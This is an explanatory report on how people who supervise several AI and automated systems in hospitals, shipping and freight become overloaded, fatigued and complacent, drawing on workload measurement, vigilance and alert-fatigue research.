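# Cognitive overload and human error among people who supervise several AI systems in healthcare and logistics

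## What does it mean to supervise several AI systems at once?

Supervising AI systems means watching, checking and responding to software that does part of a job a person used to do directly. Nurses, doctors, ship's officers and warehouse managers now do some of this work, as do the remote assistants who advise self-driving vehicles. Engineers use the term supervisory control for monitoring automated systems and stepping in when needed. Research on supervisory control comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of that research concerns conventional alarms, autopilots and industrial controls, and predates the spread of machine learning.

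*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, November 2026), a study from the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, follows a nurse called Susan through a twelve-hour night shift. Susan is fictional, but Wells and Park based her shift on the experiences of real nurses. A scheduling program has given her a shift she asked not to work, and all week she has found nobody with the authority to override it. While she is in Room 403, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, interrupts her with an alert that a patient in Room 412 is at risk of falling. Later she checks for errors in AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for a patient in Room 409. An on-screen AI nurse, meant to make discharges easier, cannot understand the accent of an older man in Room 400, who throws a shoe at the screen. By 7 a.m. she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

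She does not supervise all eight systems. If anything, the scheduling program directs her work. But Wells and Park left out older tools such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds up points by fixed rules, so a real ward has more automation than their count suggests.

Wells and Park based their account on eight focus groups, held between April and June 2026 with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a September workshop that drew about 60 people, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. Every participant belonged to one union, National Nurses United. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, by Mills Rodrigo, describes it as an earlier and stronger critic of AI than other US unions. HCA Healthcare, the hospital company that uses the scheduling program Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were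 not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect. HCA also said that nursing managers in its hospitals can change or override the schedules, but a psychiatric nurse from Missouri said this was not true at his workplace. Wells and Park concede that they cannot tell how common the experiences are, so HCA's objection is fair against any claim about frequency. The objection concerned the scheduling program, though, and does not bear on whether nurses do the other kinds of work in Susan's shift.

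### Four kinds of demand

In *Automation*, the engineer Sheridan divided the supervision of machines in factories, process plants, aircraft and hospitals into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Nurses and warehouse managers rarely plan or program the software, because the vendor and the employer do that. The person on shift monitors, diagnoses and intervenes. When several systems are running, this means watching displays, answering alerts, verifying output and reconciling conflicting results.

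Watching displays is the most familiar of these. A nurse in Nevada told Wells and Park that his hospital had replaced the sitters who each watched one patient at risk of falling. El Financiero reported that a single remote worker, whom the nurse believed to be in Oregon, watched patients in five facilities instead. The nurse did not know how many patients there were in total. In logistics, an officer on a ship's bridge scans radar and an electronic chart throughout the watch, and a warehouse manager follows productivity dashboards like those Amazon uses.

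An alert is any message, sound or flag that calls for a person's attention. *AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American, describes how one interrupted Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. He was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The flag led the charge nurse to tell him to put her in a room immediately. In freight, an alert might be a request for help from a self-driving truck that has stopped at an unfamiliar road layout. The remote assistant has to drop the current task, work out where the truck is and what is blocking it, and answer.

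Verification means checking an AI system's output against the evidence before relying on it. This work is less visible and easier to skimp on. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes nurses testing a phone app from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The app records a conversation with a patient and places the relevant parts, such as a pain score, in the record for the nurse to review and file. Unless she replays the conversation, she is checking the entries against her memory. A freight planner does the same kind of job when checking a computer-generated delivery route against drivers' permitted hours and the opening times of the loading docks.

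Supervisors have to reconcile sources that give different answers. Suppose a program rates a patient's risk of deterioration as low while the bedside monitor shows falling blood pressure. The nurse must decide which to believe, and may not know what data the rating used. A ship's officer faces a similar choice when radar and a nearby vessel's own broadcast give different positions for that vessel. The number of potential conflicts grows faster than the number of systems, since three systems form three pairs and eight form 28. Most pairs never bear on the same question (a scheduling program will not contradict a heart monitor), so the number of pairs that can conflict is well below 28.

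A new AI system does not necessarily increase total workload. According to a University of California account of AI in its own hospitals, every emergency patient could once be put through the labour-intensive sepsis protocol, with repeated fluids and checks. Staff there credit a predictive model with helping them rule out patients who are not at serious risk. The university is describing its own programme and gives no figures, but a system could plausibly add alerts and verification while removing a larger amount of other work.

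### Workload, overload, fatigue and burnout

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and memory that a task takes up at a given moment. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions and noted that many describe how much of a person's capacity a task uses, but not what happens when the task needs more capacity than the person has.

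Cognitive overload occurs when tasks demand more attention or memory than a person has, so that the person drops something, delays it or does it badly. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare the time needed with the time available. If four alerts arrive together, each takes three minutes to resolve, and all need an answer within ten minutes, a nurse needs twelve minutes but has only ten. The ratio is 1.2, and at least one alert will wait too long. A nurse who has enough time can still be overloaded by holding several half-finished tasks in memory. The review protocol *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* describes poorer performance as a result of both overload and underload, which is too little demand.

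Overload can begin in the first ten minutes of a shift and end as soon as the alerts stop. Mental fatigue, a decline in alertness and willingness to exert effort, builds up over hours of demanding work and persists through a lull. Susan could be overloaded at 7.10 p.m., before she is tired, and tired at 5 a.m. on a silent ward. Overload and fatigue interact because a tired person has less attention to give, so a burst of alerts that was manageable in the evening may not be before dawn. Burnout develops over months or years of chronic stress at work and shows as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of achieving little. A night's sleep may clear fatigue but will not clear burnout. Popular labels such as "AI brain fry", which comes from a survey of workers who use AI, tend not to distinguish between these conditions.

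Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For a ship's officer, that means seeing another vessel, recognising that it is on a crossing course, and expecting it to pass ahead in six minutes. A heavy workload does not always reduce situation awareness, and a supervisor with little to do can still be badly informed. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies, Hart (2006) found that the correlation between workload and situation awareness was sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes absent.

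Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The American Nurses Association named it a primary risk to patient safety in a 2026 consensus report on AI (Pennic, 2026, *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*). Automation bias differs from overload because it can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion even when they have ample time to check it.

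### How researchers measure workload

The most common instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which the US space agency developed for aviation in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. They also look at every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributes more to workload as they understand it. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*, and the overall score combines the weights with the ratings *r*:

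$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

A nurse might rate an alert-filled hour, in the order above, at 80, 20, 90, 40, 70 and 60 out of 100, where a high performance rating means she thinks she did poorly. If her weights are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1, her weighted score is about 75. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 60. In the 29 comparisons Hart found, the plain average was more sensitive than the weighted score in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

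The score has no threshold above which workload is too high. Hart, who helped create the scale, wrote that researchers were a long way from a "redline" that would apply across different tasks, because people rate relative to what they have just been through. A score given at 7 a.m. also doesn't isolate the worst ten minutes of the night. Asking during the work can interrupt it. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* describes an experiment in which people controlled a robot from a distance. After pilot trials, researchers dropped the full questionnaire because participants had to leave the controls to fill it in, and asked for three spoken ratings after each trial instead. Experts may also play down how hard they found a task when admitting strain could count against them. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* raises this problem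 for pilots, and it could as easily affect nurses or ships' officers.

The ratings are also weak evidence of how well someone is performing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, listed ten performance results from attention-demanding tasks, each from a study of 101 to 342 people. People who reported higher workload performed worse on only four. In one study, which resembled supervising a machine, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. Their workload scores correlated weakly with the number of changes they detected (−0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation) and hardly at all with the number of threats they identified (−0.02). Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, compared the NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire on a computer task. They found little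 evidence that the two measured the same thing or that either detected differences of interest to designers.

A second task can measure workload without relying on what people say about it. For instance, the researcher asks someone to press a button at each tone while the main work continues, and times the presses. Slower presses suggest less spare capacity, and they can appear while performance on the main job still looks steady. This makes the method especially attractive for studying supervisors, whose main job may offer nothing to score for long stretches. But Longo and colleagues point out that the second task can disturb the work being measured, and that it detects only large changes in workload. On a live ward, it would also demand some of the nurse's attention.

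Physiological signs can indicate mental workload without requiring people to answer questions or do extra tasks. As workload rises, heart rate tends to increase, pupils widen, and brain rhythms shift. Japanese researchers found that the nose temperature of ships' navigators tracked the broad trend of their workload, while variation in the interval between heartbeats captured quick changes better. But these signs also change for other reasons. Walking down a corridor raises the heart rate, and pupils react to the light of a screen.

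Longo and colleagues report that pupil size stops responding to workload once a person is overloaded, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning. The response may even reverse. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* cites an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and smaller when the game was easier or harder. If so, the same pupil size could indicate either a comfortable player or an overloaded one.

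Physiological signals also don't agree reliably with what people report. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, a 2026 study of smart hearing protection, compared skin conductance with a surgical version of the NASA questionnaire across six scales and four multitasking conditions. The correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.351, and none was statistically significant. Longo and colleagues recommend using questionnaires, performance and physiology together. Matthews and colleagues doubt that the three reflect one underlying quantity. One solution they suggest is to judge each measure by whether it predicts something of practical importance. In a hospital or on a ship, the obvious outcome to predict is human error.

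### Kinds of error

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason defined errors as planned actions that fail to reach their goal for reasons other than chance, and sorted them by where the failure arises. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, as when a nurse means to open an alert and clicks "dismiss". In a lapse, memory fails, as when she puts off an alert to finish giving a medicine and forgets to return to it. In a mistake, she does what she intended but the plan is wrong, as when she dismisses a true sepsis alert because she takes it for another false one. Automation bias typically produces mistakes, since the person intends to accept the suggestion and does not realize it is wrong.

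These errors can also be divided by outcome. A supervisor can miss a real event, either because no alert came or because she overrode (dismissed) one. Or she can act on a false alert, and give a patient fluids he did not need or turn a ship away from a vessel that was never on a collision course. Efforts to avoid one of these errors tend to increase the other. Suppose that ten of the 100 alerts in a shift point to real events. A nurse who responds to all 100 misses no real events but makes 90 unnecessary responses. If she responds to a random half, she will on average miss five real events and make 45 unnecessary responses.

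When a person supervises one system, responding to a false alert wastes effort, interrupts them and may cause harm. With several systems, it also takes time needed for real events elsewhere, so acting on a false alert in Room 412 can cause the supervisor to miss a real one in Room 403.

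## Why does monitoring several systems tire people and overload them?

Supervisors miss things even when they have time to spare. Memory and eyesight have limits, alertness fades, and people who rely on a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. Psychologists have mostly studied these weaknesses in laboratories, with clock hands, dials and simulated cockpits. The few experiments on people who supervise AI agents are recent.

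### Limited memory and the cost of switching

Working memory holds whatever a person is using at the moment, such as a blood pressure that a nurse has just read and wants to compare with the next one. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a proposal for managing cybersecurity alerts on submarines, cites research that puts the limit of working memory at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. An experienced nurse might store "probably septic" as one chunk, where a student has to store a temperature, a heart rate, a breathing rate and a blood pressure separately.

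Suppose a nurse is keeping four things in mind: a drip in Room 409 will soon run out, a colleague wants help turning a patient, a blood result is due, and she has put off a sepsis alert. When a fall alert comes in from Room 412, she may forget one of the four, the kind of error Reason called a lapse. Conklin and colleagues write that thinking collapses, rather than just slowing down, once a person goes over the limit. That is probably too strong for a hospital ward, where people write on their hands, leave alerts open on the screen and ask each other for reminders.

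Conklin and colleagues expect the limit on working memory to matter most on a submarine when one person has to follow two situations at once. They describe a technician who tracks other vessels while watching a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. If tracking the vessels fills working memory, the technician may see a slow series of medium-severity alerts from different parts of the network without connecting them. Acute stress makes this worse by narrowing attention. Conklin and colleagues present their design as a hypothesis and have not yet tested it against crews' performance.

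Switching between tasks also slows people down. In simple laboratory tasks, people respond more slowly just after a change of task than when they repeat the same one, and advance warning shortens the delay without removing it. These delays are usually well under a second. A nurse who switches forty times an hour and loses half a second each time loses only 20 seconds. Getting back into a complicated situation takes much longer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay on industrial process control, describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for the plant. In that time they formed predictions and made decisions about the process that no dial displayed.

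A remote assistant helping a stopped truck has to understand the road situation within moments, then put it out of mind when the next truck needs help. Bainbridge cites evidence that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch. Supervisors responding to alerts rarely have that choice.

### Competition for the same attention

According to multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from around 1980, people have several partly separate supplies of attention. Seeing and hearing draw on different supplies, as do handling words and judging positions. Two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same supply, so two visual displays should interfere with each other more than a display and a voice do. For example, a ship's officer cannot read the radar and the electronic chart at once, because reading one means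 looking away from the other, but can watch the radar while a colleague reads out the distance of the nearest vessel.

A spoken distance still uses working memory, because the officer has to understand it and work out what it means for the ship's course. An officer who misses a spoken message also can't look back at it, as they could with a number on a screen.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) measured how visual tasks compete. Twenty-four young adults worked at a monitor with three windows that roughly imitated a cockpit. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred in one window, watched four meters for out-of-range pointers in another, and switched pumps on and off in the third to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Three groups of six worked for ten minutes by hand, ten with one task automated and ten by hand again, and repeated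 the sequence four times. The other six never had automation.

Automating one task generally helped people with the others. For example, they responded faster to straying pointers when software took over tracking or fuel management. But the gains shrank with practice, and people did not use the freed attention to check the software very closely. The researchers built small faults into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked people to report any they noticed. People reported half of the faults in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. These percentages are rough because each group had only six people. All three tasks were visual, so the experiment is evidence that visual tasks compete with one another, but it does not show whether spoken information would have competed less.

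### Why watching is hard work

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn how long a radar operator on an aircraft should work at a stretch. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test, in which people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face by the same distance every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, so 1 per cent of the movements were skips.

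After the first half-hour, people missed many more of the clock's skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a session of one or two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully. In another version, people also waited for instructions by telephone. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. But waiting for the call had made them worse at the clock task overall. This doesn't fit well with a simple reading of multiple resource theory, because one task used hearing and the other used sight.

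For a long time the usual explanation was boredom, and some researchers still defend it. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008), in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, describe two rival explanations. In one, the task demands so little that arousal drops and people stop controlling their attention. In the other, the task uses up their capacity for sustained mental effort. Helton and Russell (2015) call these the underload and overload models.

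Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and firmly concluded that monitoring overloads people. After a monitoring task, people rate its workload as high, and higher still when the signals are harder to process. They also become less engaged and more distressed as the task gets more difficult. Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain change as people detect fewer signals.

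Warm and colleagues also compared tasks where people must remember the standard for judging each signal with tasks where everything they need is in view. A nurse judging whether a patient is breathing faster than an hour ago is doing the first kind of task, unless the monitor plots the last hour. Warm and colleagues take the differences between the two kinds as evidence that watching uses up a limited mental resource.

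Mackworth's telephone call is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply run out of attention. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, cite a later experiment in which accuracy also recovered, returning to its starting level after the experimenters told people that the time left in the task depended on how well they did. Sharpe and Tyndall prefer an account in which control over attention weakens with time, so the mind wanders. This account fits quick recoveries better. It would also explain why a supervisor who has drifted for an hour can respond well once something obvious happens, though that is little help if the signal is faint.

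The theories differ on what schedulers should do during a dull monitoring shift. If boredom is the cause, extra activity should help, but if the work is exhausting, extra activity should make things worse. Either theory supports giving people a break.

Monitoring can become unreliable in less than half an hour. Sharpe and Tyndall report studies of lifeguards in which detection fell within five minutes when the scene was complex. Experienced lifeguards kept scanning more efficiently than novices, but training does not remove the problem. Sharpe and Tyndall also cite research on elite military personnel who could not keep up high vigilance indefinitely.

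Bainbridge concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails, which is another unlikely fault. She observed that asking operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

### Complacency

In this field, complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people did a simulated flying task in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic monitor checked the instruments and dealt with most of the malfunctions. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and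 high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describes a very similar experiment with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability the monitor caught 14 and left two for the person, who had ten seconds to respond to each. At low reliability it caught nine and left seven. People whose monitor varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of what it missed, but people whose monitor had constant reliability stayed well below that. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the monitor off. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

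People neglected a constant monitor that missed seven malfunctions in 16 about as much as one that missed two, with no significant difference between them. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine when they first meet it and keep it if the machine doesn't change. The instructions may explain some of the neglect. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, although they also warned them that the monitor was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a reasonable way to divide attention.

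The effect depended on people having several things to do. When monitoring was the only task in the 1993 study, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Mackworth's watchers also had only one task, but they began to slip after about half an hour. The 1993 sessions lasted only that long, so the two results may not conflict.

A heavy workload does not always make people rely on automation. Bainbridge cites a 1972 study in which people left most decisions to a computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Whether a busy supervisor neglects a system or overrides it probably depends on whether its mistakes are visible.

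Language models could make the problem worse because they can explain and qualify their own answers. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (2026), Hallsworth argues that a supervisor who reads a fluent, hedged explanation may feel that something inside the system has already checked the answer, and so check it less. He does not test this with an experiment. He also cites recent work suggesting that the more accurate an AI system becomes, the more it costs to pay someone to supervise it properly.

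### Lost awareness and fading skill

Even a supervisor who notices that something is wrong may no longer know enough to fix it. Bainbridge argues that people are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice at the controls. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Yet operators usually take over when something unusual is happening, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

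Automation can also hide a fault while it is still small. A controller that keeps correcting for a leak or a blockage holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. If a ventilator automatically raises the oxygen whenever a patient's blood oxygen dips, the blood oxygen reading looks fine while the lungs get worse, and a nurse who looks only at that reading will learn of the problem late.

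Hallsworth blames the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 on the pilots losing skills they had not used for years. The autopilot disconnected at high altitude, a pilot put the aircraft into a stall, and the crew misread their instruments. However, the effects of lost skill cannot be separated from those of surprise and time pressure in a single accident. Doctors are now having a similar debate about whether endoscopists lose skill by working with AI.

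A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended its main result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call this result the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is higher when software does more of the work at a given stage or continues to a later stage. In a hospital, the stages might be pointing out an abnormal heart rate, suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a drug, and giving the drug through an automatic pump.

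For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
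| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result is the least certain. Six experiments found less workload with more automation, two found more workload and four found no difference. A later meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), also started from mixed findings, as some earlier studies had found about as much workload in partly automated cars as in manual driving.

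The cockpit experiment helps explain why the same automation improves performance when it works and harms it when it fails. Suppose an operator uses the monitor that catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, leaving her two to find. If she finds one, they catch 15 together, probably more than she would have caught alone while doing two other tasks. She feels less busy and checks the meters less. If the monitor then fails, she has to find all 16 herself. At the same rate of one in two, she would miss eight, and she may well do worse because she is out of practice and doesn't know which meters have been drifting.

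The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared software that only informs people with software that chooses an action for them. In these experiments, the correlation between automation and routine performance was 0.68, and the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers think people stay familiar with a situation by choosing actions themselves, and lose that familiarity when the software chooses. By that reasoning, a program that recommends fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis carries more risk than one that displays her falling blood pressure. The −0.90 deserves some caution because only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure.

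Fourteen of the 18 also used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and the measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, answered these criticisms and maintained that the effect may not carry over to complex work. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also studied experts in a complex simulation, using three realistic levels of automation, and confirmed some of the laboratory results.

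Nurses and ship's officers are experts too, so they may cope better than the students did. But nuclear operators regularly rehearse failures on simulators, and few wards rehearse the failure of a prediction model. The length of exposure to automation probably matters as well. In the three-window experiment of 1992, people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation were no worse at it than before, but Bainbridge was writing about years of automation.

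### Too little and too much in one shift

Hallsworth distinguishes between people who have too much to check and people who have so little to do that their attention fades. He adds that the same person can face both problems on the same day, and that the remedies are almost opposite. For example, a remote worker who watches video of patients at risk of falling, like the one the Nevada nurse described, may see nothing of interest for an hour at 3 a.m., when nearly everyone is asleep. By 6.30 several patients may be awake, with two trying to get out of bed and a nurse phoning about a third.

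During the quiet hour, the worker would benefit from having more to do, or from someone else taking over for a while. At 6.30 the worker needs fewer tasks, and could use software that holds back routine messages and deals with simple requests. But if that software is left on all night, the worker has even less to do in the quiet hour, and any extra duties added to keep the worker alert are still there at 6.30. *What to Automate* (2013) traces many of the disappointments of automation to designers who fix its type and level in advance.

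Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit, so help seems most useful when workload is already high. In another study, the computer took over some decisions as soon as one task was waiting if the person was steering by hand, but only once three were waiting if the autopilot was steering. Such a rule needs a good measure of how busy someone is. It can also backfire, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge about their own design, because people who see fewer cases when they are busy may learn to approve whatever the software decides.

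A quiet spell does not restore people as a rest would. If Warm and colleagues are right, the remote worker has spent the hour before 6.30 doing tiring and mildly distressing work, and starts the busy period with less attention to give. Hallsworth suggests that fatigue can in turn affect monitoring, because people who are too exhausted to catch errors may stop caring whether they catch them. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a great deal of AI oversight reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue. People whose jobs are demanding for other reasons may also do more oversight, so the survey cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue.

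The strain of monitoring depends on more than the amount of work. A preliminary 1979 study of control-room jobs, which Bainbridge summarises, linked low stress and good health to complex processes that operators could understand and control. It linked high stress to fast-moving processes and to frequent actions that operators could not carry out directly at their controls. By that account, a nurse would find a scheduling program she cannot override more stressful than a harder task she controls.

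### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a laboratory instrument. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents at an X-ray facility. For each correction, the researchers recorded who had made the error, who caught it and who fixed it. The person caught 12 per cent of the agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third.

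Those low shares partly reflect who was good at what. The agents tended to find faults by reading code and logs, while the person more often noticed that a result made no scientific sense, especially when an agent had drawn it as a picture. Most corrections involved at least two team members, and the same member made, caught and fixed the error in only 7 to 13 per cent of them. The person also lost track of events. In the third experiment, the person said the team had collected no data yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on disk. The researchers counted corrections, so these figures leave out any errors that nobody noticed. The shares also don't show whether the cause was overload, complacency or a sensible division of labour.

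Agents seem to get better results when a person can step in. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems for web browsing and other computer work in which agents that a person could review and steer along the way did better than agents working alone. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), checking only the finished product does not reliably catch the patterns of error that agents make, so someone has to supervise while the agent is working. Like the participants in Mackworth's clock test, the supervisor must then watch a long series of mostly correct steps for the occasional wrong one.

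Supervising several agents at once also strains the supervisor's memory. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review with no experiment of its own, describes supervisors who face so many plausible outputs and options that they struggle to decide anything. Agents also pass work to one another. If one misreads a delivery address and another plans a route to it, the route may look correct, and a dispatcher who checks only the route will miss the mistake.

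## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

Alert fatigue is a slower or less frequent response to alerts after exposure to many of them. It differs from mental fatigue in that even a well-rested person can have it. A nurse just back from a week's holiday may dismiss a sepsis alert in the first minute of her shift because she learned months ago that most of them are false. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, put the override rate for drug interaction alerts above 90 per cent. Whether that is a failure depends largely on how many of the alerts deserved a response.

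### Most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients for a condition that 1 per cent of them have. It flags 80 per cent of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags eight of the ten patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 who do not. Staff receive 107 alerts, of which eight, or about 7 per cent, are real.

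That 7 per cent is the model's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that point to a real event. If *p* is the event rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

The top line is the share of all checks that produce a true alert (0.008 in the example), and the bottom line adds the share that produce a false one (0.099). False alerts dominate when events are rare, because the model checks far more healthy patients than sick ones. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would lift the positive predictive value only to 9 per cent, while raising the specificity from 90 to 99 per cent would lift it to about 45 per cent. Moving the original model to a ward where 10 per cent of patients have the condition would have about the same effect, so one program can seem useful in intensive care and a nuisance on a general ward.

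A vendor can cut false alerts by raising the score at which the model flags a patient, but then the model misses more real cases. Since a missed case of sepsis looks much worse than an unnecessary bedside visit, vendors and hospitals have good reason to set the score low and accept the false alerts.

Few people work out the positive predictive value from a vendor's figures. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which 48 physicians had to calculate it for two cancers and two other diseases. They got the right answer in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities, and in 46 per cent when given counts of patients, like the ones above. A doctor who hears that a model is "80 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific" will probably expect far more than one real alert in 13.

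### Adding up alerts across systems

A model that raises a false alert on 10 per cent of patients per shift produces about three false alerts on a 30-bed ward. If the ward has five such models, each watching for a different problem, it gets about 15 false alerts per shift. If the models' errors are independent, each patient has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one, so the alerts are spread over about 12 patients.

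If a hospital tests five AI models separately and finds that each produces three false alerts per shift, it may approve them all without anyone considering the combined total of 15.

Real models are unlikely to be independent, because several may use the same heart rate or blood test. Correlation changes how false alerts are spread among patients, but the total stays at 15 as long as each model keeps its own rate of false alerts. If all five models always gave false alerts for the same patients, three patients would have five each and the other 27 would have none. If half of each model's false alerts came from a shared cause, such as a loose sensor that sets off all five at once, about eight patients would have false alerts, compared with 12 if the models were independent.

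Fewer affected patients probably means less walking, but duplicate alerts can mislead, because a second alert looks like confirmation even when it adds no information. Suppose two sepsis models are each as accurate as the one above and make independent errors. If both flag the same patient, the chance that the patient has sepsis rises from 7 per cent with one flag to 39 per cent with two. If the second model merely repeats the errors of the first, the chance stays at 7 per cent. A nurse who sees two flags usually cannot tell which is the case.

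### Answering some alerts and not others

People learn how often alerts are true and respond accordingly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of their participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms proved true, which is called probability matching or response matching. According to Schuler, the other 10 per cent or so tended to ignore every alarm when 25 per cent were true and to answer every alarm when 75 per cent were true.

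Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones, although it feels like a fair compromise. If 70 per cent of alerts are true, a person who answers all of them is right 70 per cent of the time. A person who answers a random 70 per cent is right only 58 per cent of the time, because some of the ignored alerts are true and some of the answered ones are false. The result is worse when real events are rare. A nurse who matched her responses to the 107 alerts in the example would answer eight, and on average would find fewer than one of the eight real cases.

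Nurses decide which alarms to answer partly from what they know about their patients, such as who has just come back from surgery and who always sets off the monitor by lying on the sensor. The participants in Bliss and his co-workers' study had much less information.

Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect automated aid, usually a simulated warning system. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value), the rate at which people followed alarms without checking them rose by roughly 7 percentage points. As alarms became less trustworthy, people ignored more of them but also checked the underlying information more often. People mostly followed alarms without checking when the positive predictive value was above about 70 per cent, and mostly checked when it was lower. The 70 per cent figure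 is rough because only three of the studies measured checking after an alarm.

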